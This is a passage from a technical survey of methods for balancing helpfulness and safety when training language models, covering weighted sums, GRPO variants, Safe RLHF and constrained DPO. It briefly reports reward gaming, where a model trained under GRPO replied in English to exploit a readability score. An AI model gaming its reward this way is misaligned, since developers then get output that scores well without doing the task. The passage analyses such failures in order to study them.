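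Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on long-form question answering and, with 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, on helpfulness and harmlessness. It matched or outperformed reinforcement learning on the weighted sum while using about a third of the computation. Each new set of weights still requires another training run, but the reward models can be reused.

### Which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

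The standard objection to weighted sums is that they miss parts of the Pareto front. In the example, A's weighted score is $10w_u$, C's is $10w_s$, and B's is always 4. No weighting ranks B first, even though no other single response dominates it. That would require both weights to be below 0.4, but they add up to 1.

But a policy can randomise. A model that gives answer A half the time and C half the time averages 5 on both objectives, which beats B. Choosing between any two policies with a biased coin gives average scores anywhere on the straight line joining theirs. The attainable averages therefore form a convex set (one without dents). Every point on the front of a convex set maximises some weighted sum, so weighted sums are enough when every possible policy is allowed. A language model can randomise this way without a separate coin, because suitable next-token probabilities can produce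 any distribution over responses.

Convexity is harder to prove for agents that take many actions and choose each one from the current state alone. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the set of attainable averages is convex for these agents too. Researchers had assumed for more than a decade that it was not, and had blamed weighted sums for missing good policies.

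Lu and colleagues found a different reason for the poor results. Most reinforcement learning algorithms favour policies that always take the same action, but most points on the front require policies that randomise. It is also nearly impossible to set the weights exactly right. In the example, A, C and every mixture of the two get the same score when the weights are exactly equal, so training might return any of them. At any other weights, it returns pure A or pure C.

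To address this, they added a bonus for randomness, which curves the front so that each set of weights selects one policy and a small change in the weights changes the policy only slightly. On four simulated robot-control tasks, this performed better and varied less between runs than earlier weighted-sum algorithms, although too large a bonus lowered the final scores. In RLHF, the KL penalty has a similar effect, as the table shows for $\beta = 1$. But some developers set the penalty very low. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) uses 0.001 when training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with LoRA on a helpfulness reward and a safety reward, and a penalty that small can do little to smooth the choice of policy.

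The convexity argument also assumes that every policy is available, but a network with a limited number of parameters can represent only some of them. One setting of its weights might produce A and another C, while no setting produces an even mixture and also behaves well on every other prompt. Averaging two networks' parameters is not the same as averaging their outputs, so the attainable set can have dents, and maximizing a weighted sum can't find the points inside them. The argument is weaker for low-rank adapters (LoRA), which allow fewer policies than full fine-tuning. The mathematics doesn't show how large the dents are in practice.

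Other formulas can reach points inside a dent. Weighted-Chebyshev scalarisation multiplies each objective's shortfall from its best possible value by a weight, and minimises the largest result. With equal weights and a best value of 10, A and C each fall short by 10 on one objective, while B falls short by at most 6. B is therefore the best choice if the model must always give the same response. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines this formula with reinforcement learning for rewards that make the problem non-convex. It proves how many samples the method needs to get close to a Pareto-stationary point. No small step from such a point improves every objective, but the point can still lie well inside the front.

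### When the average is the wrong target

The even mixture of A and C scores higher than B on average, but it gives the complete answer to half the people who send the risky prompt. If one such answer is enough to cause harm, the higher average offers little protection. B gives everyone the same moderate level of safety.

Peng, Tian and Fain analyse one response to this problem in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, which is to combine the scores of each outcome with a nonlinear function before averaging. Suppose the function multiplies usefulness by safety. B scores 16, while A and C both score 0, so any mixture of A and C also averages 0. Averaging first would give the even mixture $5 \times 5 = 25$ and put it ahead of B again. For a weighted sum the order makes no difference, so it cannot distinguish the coin-flipping policy from one whose every response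 scores 5 on both objectives.

### Scales and normalisation

When objectives have equal weights, those whose rewards vary more have more influence on the combined score. Bradley-Terry rewards measure how reliably people choose one response over another, so if annotators disagree more about safety than about usefulness, the safety rewards will be closer together. A plain sum then gives safety less influence, regardless of its importance. MODPO has the same problem because of its margin term.

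Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out the effect for GRPO. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses and computes an advantage for each, which determines how strongly training encourages it:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

GRPO computes the advantage of response $j$ by subtracting the group's mean from $R_j$, the sum of the response's rewards, and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the sum. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first has little effect on training. MO-GRPO normalises each reward separately before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71.

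In one test, Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under ordinary GRPO, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, because the model had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by replying in English. A judge model preferred its output to the original model's 36% of the time, compared with 69% for a model trained with MO-GRPO.

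The readability score had a loophole, as a safety score does if any refusal satisfies it. In a similar test with Chinese, 69% of GRPO's outputs were not in Chinese, and its win rate was 33%. With the same flawed score, MO-GRPO reduced wrong-language outputs to 6% and reached a win rate of 72%. Correcting the score by adding a penalty for the wrong language worked about as well, reducing such outputs to 1% under ordinary GRPO and raising its win rate to 72%. Using both remedies raised the win rate only slightly further, to 74%.

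NVIDIA's *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that summing rewards before normalising them also discards information. Suppose two responses are scored on two yes-or-no rewards, and the first response earns neither. GRPO gives the responses advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second earns one reward or both, so training does not encourage earning both any more strongly. GDPO normalises each reward separately, as MO-GRPO does, which doubles the advantages to −1.41 and 1.41 when the second response earns both. It then normalises the sums across the whole batch, so that adding more rewards does not enlarge the updates.

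Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to use software tools, once with GRPO and once with GDPO. GDPO had higher accuracy (32.8% versus 30.2%) and more correct formatting (80.7% versus 76.3%). They also tested mathematics and programming, but not safety or fairness.

Normalising each objective separately also has drawbacks. If every response to a harmless prompt is safe, the safety scores may differ only by noise, yet dividing by a tiny standard deviation gives that noise as much influence as real differences in helpfulness. Equal influence can also prevent progress on conflicting objectives. When Ichihara and colleagues used MO-GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with a quality reward that favoured long answers and another reward for keeping to a target length, neither score changed much. They consider this the right outcome, but a developer who wanted progress on one objective would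 have to choose unequal weights.

Even then, the weights may not have the expected effect. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, to solve mathematics problems correctly and within a length limit. The length limit was much easier to satisfy, so the model learned it first. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers were too long, but lowering it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

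Giving credit for staying within the length limit only when the answer was correct worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. A developer could similarly reward helpfulness only when a response passes a safety threshold.

The balance between objectives also depends on how many scores measure each one. Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025) warn in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* that combining rewards can produce very uneven results when most objectives are similar and a few conflict with them. If a developer measures helpfulness with three similar scores and safety with one, weighting all four equally gives helpfulness three-quarters of the total.

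### Weights that depend on the prompt

With a fixed weight, a one-point change in safety changes the combined score by the same amount in every conversation. Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *SPA*, object that this can make a model too cautious in some contexts and too permissive in others. The objection is weaker if the safety score already reflects the stakes. If all the responses to a recipe request are equally safe, safety doesn't affect their ranking, whatever its weight, but a well-designed safety score will drop sharply for a response that could help someone build a weapon. Fixed weights fail when the scores are not comparable across prompts, or when the acceptable level of risk depends on who is asking and why.

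Huang and colleagues replace the weights with a strict order of priority. Their method, Self-Priority Alignment (SPA), has a model write several responses to a prompt, score them for harmlessness (or honesty) and helpfulness, and write an improved version. SPA ranks the safer response in each pair higher and uses helpfulness only to break ties. After fine-tuning on these pairs, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct each improved on both objectives.

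A strict order would rank C above B and B above A, so it would favour the refusal even if it were only slightly safer and much less useful. SPA avoids much of this problem by keeping a prompt only if the improved response beat all the others on both safety and helpfulness. Its good results may therefore be weak evidence of how it performs on prompts where the safest response is not the most helpful.

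Another option is to let the safety standard vary. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a reward model that takes a written safety policy and the conversation as input and returns a graded score. Its training data include stricter and looser versions of the guidelines. A developer can then use the same reward model for a children's tutor and a security-research tool, and can train on its scores directly with reinforcement learning. Adaptive penalties and gradient-based weights also vary, but they change during training and do not depend on the prompt.

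### Combined scores in deployed models

Meta trained Llama 2, released in 2023, with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The combined score used only the safety score if the prompt was tagged as potentially risky or the response fell below a safety threshold, and only the helpfulness score otherwise. On the risky prompt in the example, this rule would favour the refusal because helpfulness would not count.

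OpenAI's reward for GPT-5 multiplies the two scores instead. Yuan and colleagues give each response a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A response that severely or definitely violates the safety policy gets $s = 0$, so its combined score is 0 however helpful it is. Full compliance gets $s = 1$, and borderline violations fall in between. With the example's scores divided by 10, A and C score 0 and B scores $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$, so the product ranks B first, which no weighted sum could do.

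The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as clearly explaining a refusal and offering a useful alternative. A refusal like this with 0.3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety would get a combined score of 0.3, which is higher than B's. Training therefore rewards better refusals as well as better partial answers.

Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores does not impose a strict safety limit. A fully helpful response with a safety score of 0.5 gets a combined score of 0.5, more than a perfectly safe one with a helpfulness score of 0.4. Yuan and colleagues describe their aim as maximising helpfulness within the safety policy, but the formula achieves this only if the safety model scores real violations close to zero.

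The controlled comparison mentioned earlier used two models built much like OpenAI's o4-mini. The new safety training raised the helpfulness of safe responses to malicious prompts by more than 1 point on a four-point scale. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the two models on 2,000 prompts related to illicit behaviour. They judged 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to comply or refuse. They found the new model more helpful on 53% of the prompts and the other model more helpful on 30%.

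The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so this gap does not measure the effect of safety training alone. Even the controlled comparison changed both the reward and the example responses used in supervised fine-tuning, so it supports the whole training method but does not show that multiplying the scores works better than adding them.

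Neither Llama 2's rule nor OpenAI's formula has a separate score for fairness. A reward model that scores one response at a time can penalise a stereotype in that response, but it cannot measure unequal treatment, which shows up only in comparisons of responses across groups.

A more recent example of the balance between usefulness and safety is Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Reflection AI describes the 88.9% as the highest among the open-weight models on the Pareto front of its comparison.

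## Safety as a constraint with an adjustable penalty

A constraint lets the developer set the required level of safety and have the training algorithm adjust the penalty weight to meet it, instead of fixing the weight before training and accepting whatever level of safety results, as with a weighted sum. Most constrained methods build on Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues at Peking University introduced in 2023.

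### How Safe RLHF works

In Safe RLHF, annotators first mark each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. Fairness is considered only through the two categories that cover hate speech and discrimination. The annotators then rank the answers to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

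Annotators agreed on 69% of helpfulness rankings and 67% of safety rankings, compared with 62% of single overall rankings. This is probably because an overall ranking requires each annotator to weigh helpfulness against safety, and people weigh them differently.

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model $R$. The harmlessness rankings and the safe/unsafe labels together train a cost model $C$, whose score rises with harmfulness. For a pair in which annotators ranked $y_1$ as more harmful than $y_2$, the loss is

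$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_1) - C(x,y_2)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_1 C(x,y_1)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_2 C(x,y_2)\big)\big]$$

where $s$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The opening term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push the cost of unsafe answers above zero and the cost of safe answers below it.

These extra terms give the cost score a natural zero, which comparisons alone can't provide. An answer exactly on the border between safe and unsafe would have a cost of 0, and a cost of 2 means an 88% chance that annotators would call the answer unsafe. The border is only an estimate. In the first round of the experiment, the cost model classified 95.6% of test answers correctly, but a cost model fitted to data from all three rounds classified only 85.8% correctly.

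Ideally, no response would have a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead, which is a weaker requirement than a limit on individual responses. The problem becomes

$$\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le 0$$

where $J_R$ is the average reward and $J_C$ is the average cost plus a constant $d$. The constant sets how strict the limit is. With $d = 3$, the average cost must be −3 or lower.

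The Lagrangian method turns this limit into a price, using a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ that cannot be negative:

$$\max_\theta\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\theta) - \lambda J_C(\theta)$$

If the policy breaks the limit, $J_C$ is positive, and raising $\lambda$ lowers the total without bound. If the policy stays within the limit, the total is lowest at $\lambda = 0$, where the penalty disappears. The best policy for the combined problem is therefore the most helpful one that respects the limit.

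Safe RLHF approaches this solution with a primal-dual method, which alternates between two updates. PPO improves the policy on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, with a KL penalty. The gradient is divided by $1 + \lambda$, so that a high price does not make the steps larger. The multiplier then changes according to

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C(\theta_k)$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and a moving average of recent costs supplies the estimate of $J_C$. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.04$. If the average cost is 2 above the limit, $\lambda$ rises to 1.08. If it is 2 below, $\lambda$ falls to 0.92. Working with the logarithm keeps the multiplier positive.

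### The three-round experiment

Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, in three successive rounds, updating all of its weights. Each round used new answers, human labels, reward models and cost models. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the current model and added the prompts that exposed weaknesses to the training prompts.

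Human reviewers flagged 53.1% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful, and 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points over Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points. These figures measure the whole process, including two rounds of attacks and fresh labels, so they don't show how much the constraint contributed.

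Dai and colleagues tested the constraint more directly by comparing Safe RLHF with models trained on $R - \nu C$, using seven fixed values of $\nu$ from 0.01 to 100. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with those of Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 or below, or 5 or above, improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF on both objectives.

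Safe RLHF's advantage in this comparison must come either from a better weight that the seven values missed or from changing the weight during training, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two. For any fixed $\lambda$, reward minus $\lambda$ times cost is a weighted sum, so if training found the best policy each time, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier would give the same model. The practical benefit is clearer, since the method found a good weight in one run instead of seven.

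Harmlessness improved much less when Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model with the raw output of a safety classifier. The cost model learns from rankings to score the worse of two unsafe answers higher, which helps the policy improve while its answers are still unsafe.

### Why the multiplier can swing

The three responses to the risky prompt show why the right penalty can be hard to maintain. A scores 10 for usefulness and 0 for safety, B scores 4 and 4, and C scores 0 and 10. Suppose the average safety score must be at least 5. An even mixture of A and C meets this requirement with an average usefulness of 5, and no other policy that meets it is more useful.

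Up to a constant, the penalised scores are 10 for A, $4 + 4\lambda$ for B and $10\lambda$ for C. The right multiplier is $\lambda = 1$, where A and C tie at 10 and B scores 8. The table shows the best policy for $\lambda$ near 1, both without a KL penalty and with a KL penalty of strength $\beta = 2$, when the reference model assigns equal probability to the three responses.

| $\lambda$ | Best policy without a KL penalty | Average safety | A, B and C with $\beta = 2$ | Average safety |
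|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | all A | 0 | 52%, 16%, 32% | 3.8 |
| 1.0 | any mixture of A and C | 0 to 10 | 42%, 16%, 42% | 4.8 |
| 1.1 | all C | 10 | 32%, 15%, 53% | 5.9 |

Without the KL penalty, training can swing between extremes. When the multiplier is just below 1, the policy moves towards complete answers, so safety falls and the multiplier rises. Once it passes 1, the policy moves towards refusals, so safety rises above the required minimum and the multiplier falls again.

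The KL penalty damps the swing, as it smooths the choice of policy under a weighted sum. It also moves the solution slightly. At $\lambda = 1$ the average safety is a little under 5, so meeting the limit exactly requires a multiplier of about 1.015.

Overshooting can still occur because each update to the policy affects the next update to the multiplier, and vice versa. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, illustrate this with two numbers, where $p$ is updated to raise the product $pq$ and $q$ is updated to lower it. Each step adds $\alpha q$ to $p$ and subtracts $\alpha p$ from $q$. The solution is zero for both, but every step multiplies their distance from it by $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, they are 12 times as far away after 500 steps as at the start.

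Standard theory for primal-dual methods often guarantees only that the average of the policies produced during training approaches the solution. This guarantee is of limited use because developers deploy the last policy.

Li and colleagues use an optimistic update, which adjusts each variable using a prediction of how the other will change. In their experiments, they update the multiplier using $2g_t - g_{t-1}$ instead of $g_t$, where $g_t$ is the current excess over the limit. If the excess was 4 at the previous step and is 2 now, the corrected value is $2 \times 2 - 4 = 0$, so the multiplier stops rising before the policy reaches the limit. This makes an overshoot less likely.

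They prove that the last policy approaches the exact solution at a steady rate if the policy can represent any probability distribution over responses, which no network with a fixed number of weights can do. For real networks, they prove only that the last policy ends up within some distance of the best one the network can represent. That distance depends on the errors in each update. The proof also uses the natural policy gradient, whereas the experiments used PPO.

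The experiments started from Alpaca-7B and used Safe RLHF's published reward and cost models. The optimistic version met the safety limit and scored higher than the standard one on both helpfulness and safety. But Li and colleagues chose large step sizes to make the standard method unstable. Their policy learning rate was about 5 times Safe RLHF's, and their multiplier step size was 0.5, compared with Safe RLHF's 0.01 to 0.04. The result shows that the correction helps when training is unstable, but not that it improves a carefully tuned run.

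### Replacing reinforcement learning with DPO

Safe RLHF is also compute-intensive and unstable because it uses PPO. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) replaces PPO with DPO in a method called C-DPO. For a given multiplier $\lambda$, the best policy is the optimal policy for the combined reward $R - \lambda C$. DPO could find this policy from preferences based on the combined reward, but people label helpfulness and harm separately. C-DPO therefore scores the existing answers with a reward model and a cost model, then samples new preferences from the Bradley-Terry formula using the combined score. It runs DPO on these pairs, measures the new policy's average cost, adjusts $\lambda$ and repeats.

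Liu and colleagues tested C-DPO on Llama-2-7B with an average cost limit of 0. They generated five responses to each of 2,000 BeaverTails prompts and scored them with a reward model and a cost model.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO for helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| C-DPO, $\lambda = 1$ | 2.90 | −9.47 |
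| C-DPO, $\lambda = 0.4$ | 4.26 | −0.58 |

With $\lambda = 0.4$, C-DPO just met the limit and kept over two-thirds of the reward that DPO reached with no limit. Its reward was much higher than Safe RLHF's, but the comparison is uneven because the Safe RLHF model started from Alpaca-7B, which builds on an older LLaMA model. Safe RLHF's average cost was also far below the limit, so its training had traded reward for more safety than this test required. C-DPO met the limit only on average. The standard deviation of its cost was 16.7, so many individual responses had costs well above zero.

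The proof that C-DPO finds the right policy assumes that the new preference dataset is large enough and that the model fits it perfectly. C-DPO still needs a reward model and a cost model, and every change in $\lambda$ requires another DPO run.

### Computing the multiplier in advance

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, avoid the repeated runs by finding the multiplier before they train the policy. They measure safety with a score $g$ that is high for safe responses, and require the average to exceed the reference model's by a margin $b$. Let $h$ be the score after subtracting the reference model's average and the margin, so that the limit becomes $\mathbb{E}[h] \ge 0$. Putting the best policy for each $\lambda$ back into the Lagrangian leaves a function of the multiplier alone:

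$$D(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) + \lambda h(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right]\right]$$

The inner average uses only responses from the reference model, so a developer can sample and score responses once, find the $\lambda$ that minimises $D$, and then train the policy once. Because $D$ is convex, a simple search can find its global minimum. The slope of $D$ at any $\lambda$ is the amount by which the corresponding policy's average safety exceeds the requirement. In the A/B/C example with $\beta = 2$, the slope reaches zero at about 1.015, the same multiplier that the alternating method would have to find by trial and error.

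Setting the safety limit relative to the reference model's score also means that safety scores don't need a meaningful zero point, because a constant added to every score cancels out.

Huang and colleagues developed two versions. MoCAN uses reward and safety models, while PeCAN uses only preference pairs. PeCAN first trains one DPO model for helpfulness and another for safety, then calculates the scores from their probabilities. Both versions end by running DPO on pairs labelled with the combined score.

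Tests on Alpaca-7B used 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts to calculate multipliers for eight safety margins from −1.4 to 5.4. The calculation predicted the trained models' safety gains well, and the models nearly met their required margins. With GPT-4 as judge, MoCAN was the safest of the methods compared at any given level of helpfulness, including Safe RLHF's first model. PeCAN did slightly worse because its two preliminary models measured helpfulness and safety imperfectly.

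The estimate of $\lambda$ settled after about 600 prompts, but it was too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for strict margins. This is probably because the exponential heavily weights rare responses that are both helpful and safe. A small sample misses many of them, so safety appears to require giving up more helpfulness than it does.

The calculation again assumes a policy that can represent any distribution over responses. If the trained model falls short of the optimal distribution, the procedure does not correct the multiplier, whereas Safe RLHF would adjust it if the model violated the safety constraint. The accurate predictions for Alpaca-7B suggest that the gap between the trained model and the optimum was small in that case. Huang and colleagues also show that errors in the reward and safety models carry over to the result in proportion to their size.

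### Training fewer models

Safe RLHF needs a reward model, a cost model and a policy. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) need only two trained models in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*. They first train a model $\pi_u$ for usefulness with ordinary DPO. Reward differences can be computed from its probabilities, so it can replace a reward model.

They then solve the formula for the best policy for the cost, much as MODPO solves it for usefulness, and fit the result to the harm comparisons. If $y_1$ is the more harmful response in a pair and $y_2$ the less harmful one, the loss is

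$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta\,(\Delta_u - \Delta_\theta)}{\lambda}\right)\right]$$

Here $\Delta_u$ measures how far the usefulness model has shifted towards $y_1$ relative to the reference model, and $\Delta_\theta$ measures the same for the policy under training. Suppose $y_1$ is 1 point more useful but its cost is 1.5 points higher, and $\lambda = 2$. The combined score then favours $y_2$ by $2 \times 1.5 - 1 = 2$ points, and training moves the policy towards that preference.

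The simpler version of the method, PD-DPO, keeps $\lambda$ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4, which makes it a weighted sum in practice. Another version starts from the model trained with $\lambda = 2$ and adjusts $\lambda$ for 20 steps, which takes less than an hour. This version needs a cost model to measure safety, so Du and colleagues used a published one from Safe RLHF.

They compared both versions with other methods on Alpaca-7B, using reward and cost models as judges. Both versions scored best on TruthfulQA, questions that invite common misconceptions. On safety-related prompts, PD-DPO outperformed PeCAN but not the final Safe RLHF model. That model had three rounds of new labels and needed eight 80-gigabyte GPUs, while PD-DPO ran on one with 96 gigabytes. PeCAN was the only method whose listed settings used LoRA, which may partly explain its lower score.

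Du and colleagues report that adjusting the multiplier $\lambda$ improved the results considerably, but some of their other figures are hard to reconcile with this. At their chosen limit of 1.495, the adjusted model scored −3.0 for harmlessness and −10.0 for helpfulness in one set of results. In another set, the model with $\lambda$ fixed at 3 scored 10.6 and 0.1 on the same prompts and with the same judges. The adjusted model was also very sensitive to the limit. Loosening it from 1.495 to 1.5 raised helpfulness from −10.0 to −4.3 and lowered harmlessness from −3.0 to −4.5.

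The paper proves that the loss of usefulness and the amount by which the policy exceeds the safety limit shrink with more data and more iterations. The proof applies to a policy drawn at random from all the iterations, not to the last one, and assumes that each prompt-response pair has its own adjustable score. Extending it to real networks remains future work.

SafeDPO trains only one model. It needs pairs of responses ranked for helpfulness, with each response also labeled safe or unsafe (*Suan*, 2026). If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO swaps their order (*BSO*, 2026). It then runs DPO with an additional margin for pairs with one safe and one unsafe response.

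Suppose annotators label A unsafe and B and C safe. SafeDPO ranks B and C above A, and because B is more useful than C, it ranks B, the partial answer, first, which a weighted sum never does. This result depends on the labels, so if annotators labelled B unsafe, SafeDPO would rank the refusal, C, first. SafeDPO has no multiplier for adjusting the balance, and its yes-or-no labels don't distinguish minor risks from serious ones. *BSO* also points out that SafeDPO's margin is a heuristic and does not follow from the constrained problem.

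SafeDPO performed worse than PD-DPO in tests by Du and colleagues. They ran it directly on Alpaca-7B without the additional supervised fine-tuning that its creators recommend, so the results may understate the full method's performance. Another method, SACPO, trains for helpfulness and then for safety. It also needs only two models, but its guarantee assumes that the developer already knows the right multiplier.

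### Setting several limits

A developer may want limits on more than one objective. MOPO, the method from the background section that maximises one primary objective, sets a floor under each of the others. A floor under safety is the same kind of limit as a ceiling on harm, with the sign reversed. Each additional floor brings its own multiplier. With floors $b_j$, Li and colleagues' general form of the combined reward is

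$$\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y) + \sum_j \lambda_j\big(r_j(x,y) - b_j\big)$$

The weights $w_i$ apply to the objectives that the developer is willing to trade off, and the multipliers $\lambda_j$ apply to those with a required minimum. A multiplier falls to zero if the policy comfortably exceeds the corresponding minimum, so only the requirements that are hard to meet add a penalty during training.

Floors can also be incompatible. The proofs by Li, Huang and Du and their colleagues all assume that some policy meets every limit with room to spare. This is plausible for one safety limit, because a model can refuse. But a refusal would fail a usefulness floor, so a developer who sets both floors cannot rely on it. If no policy meets every floor, the multipliers keep rising and training has no solution to settle on. The experiments with C-DPO, MoCAN, PD-DPO and the optimistic method each used a single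 safety limit, so they don't show how several multipliers behave together.

### Keeping the penalty fixed

The adjustable multiplier is the source of the swings, so Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, remove it. Their method maximises

$$J_R(\theta) - \lambda \max\{J_C(\theta),\, 0\}$$

with a constant $\lambda$. The penalty applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit, so a policy earns nothing for being safer than required. In the A/B/C example, any $\lambda$ above 1 makes the even mixture of A and C the best policy. A shift towards A gains 1 point of usefulness for each point of safety lost, but the penalty is larger than 1. A shift towards C loses usefulness and gains nothing in return. The developer therefore needs a penalty that is high enough, but not one that is exactly right.

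Pandit and colleagues also bound how far the average cost of the best policy under the penalty can exceed the limit. This policy must score at least as well as the best policy that meets the limit, which incurs no penalty. Its penalty therefore cannot exceed the extra reward it gains by breaking the limit. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the excess cost is at most $R_{\max}/\lambda$. For example, if $R_{\max} = 10$ and $\lambda = 20$, the average cost can exceed the limit by at most 0.5.

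This guarantee is narrower than "certifiable" suggests, because it covers only the average cost according to the cost model, and only for the exact best policy, which PPO may not find. Pandit and colleagues also chose $\lambda$ by trying several values and picking one that balanced helpfulness and safety, rather than calculating it from the bound, so some tuning remains. A very high penalty can also make training jerky, because it applies at full strength above the cost limit and not at all below it.

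They also changed the cost model, training it on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe, without any rankings. They argue that rankings can make the model score a safe answer as unsafe merely because it is less safe than another. With $k$ answers there are $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ labels, so the comparisons could outweigh the labels. The published Safe RLHF loss doesn't quite fit this argument, because it counts both answers' labels again in every pair. But the old cost model did make errors of this kind. It scored a response as unsafe for mentioning a lockpick, although the response only advised the user to call a locksmith or wait.

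In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, counting ties as half a win, the new model's win rate against Safe RLHF was 54% for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training, the new model gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22. The new cost model scored the jailbreak answers and had also supplied the training signal for the new model, so the human comparisons are better evidence. Since both the penalty and the cost model changed, neither test shows how much of the improvement came from fixing the penalty.

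## What a safety constraint guarantees: averages, probabilities and single responses

Safe RLHF limits a model's average cost, although Dai and colleagues' stated aim was for every response to be safe. Training can make unsafe responses rarer but can't eliminate them, because a standard language model gives every possible response some probability, however small.

For the risky prompt, an even mixture of complete answers (A) and refusals (C) meets an average safety limit of 5, even though half its responses have a safety score of 0. Requiring every response to score at least 4 would select the partial answer (B) instead and lower usefulness by 1 point. If the threshold of 4 applied only to the average, a mixture of 60% complete answers and 40% refusals would meet it.

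An average limit allows unsafe responses as long as very safe ones offset them. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best policy's average cost equals the limit whenever the multiplier is above zero.

The table compares a limit on average cost with four alternatives. $C$ is the cost of a response drawn at random, and $Q(q)$ is the cost that a share $q$ of responses stay at or below. In the last row, $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on training example $i$.

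| Limit on | Requirement | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| The average | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le \tau$ | Very safe responses can offset unsafe ones |
| The average, with confidence | $\Pr(\mathbb{E}[C] \le \tau) \ge 1-\delta$ | The same, plus a small chance of missing the limit |
| The whole distribution | $Q_\pi(q) \le Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)$ for every $q$ | As much harm as the reference model causes |
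| The probability of a failure | $\Pr(C > \tau) \le \alpha$ | Failures of any severity, up to a share $\alpha$ |
| Each training example | $\ell_i \le \varepsilon$ for every $i$ | Failures on prompts outside the training data |

### The average, with statistical confidence

A developer can only estimate a model's average cost from a sample of responses, and a model that looks safe on the sample may exceed the limit in general. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. It sets some prompts aside before training and uses them for a final test. The model passes only if

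$$\bar{C} + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\, \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}} \le \tau$$

where $\bar{C}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the cost over $m$ test responses, and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If the model fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the developer can keep the old model. To make a pass more likely, training uses a deliberately pessimistic limit, on the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation.

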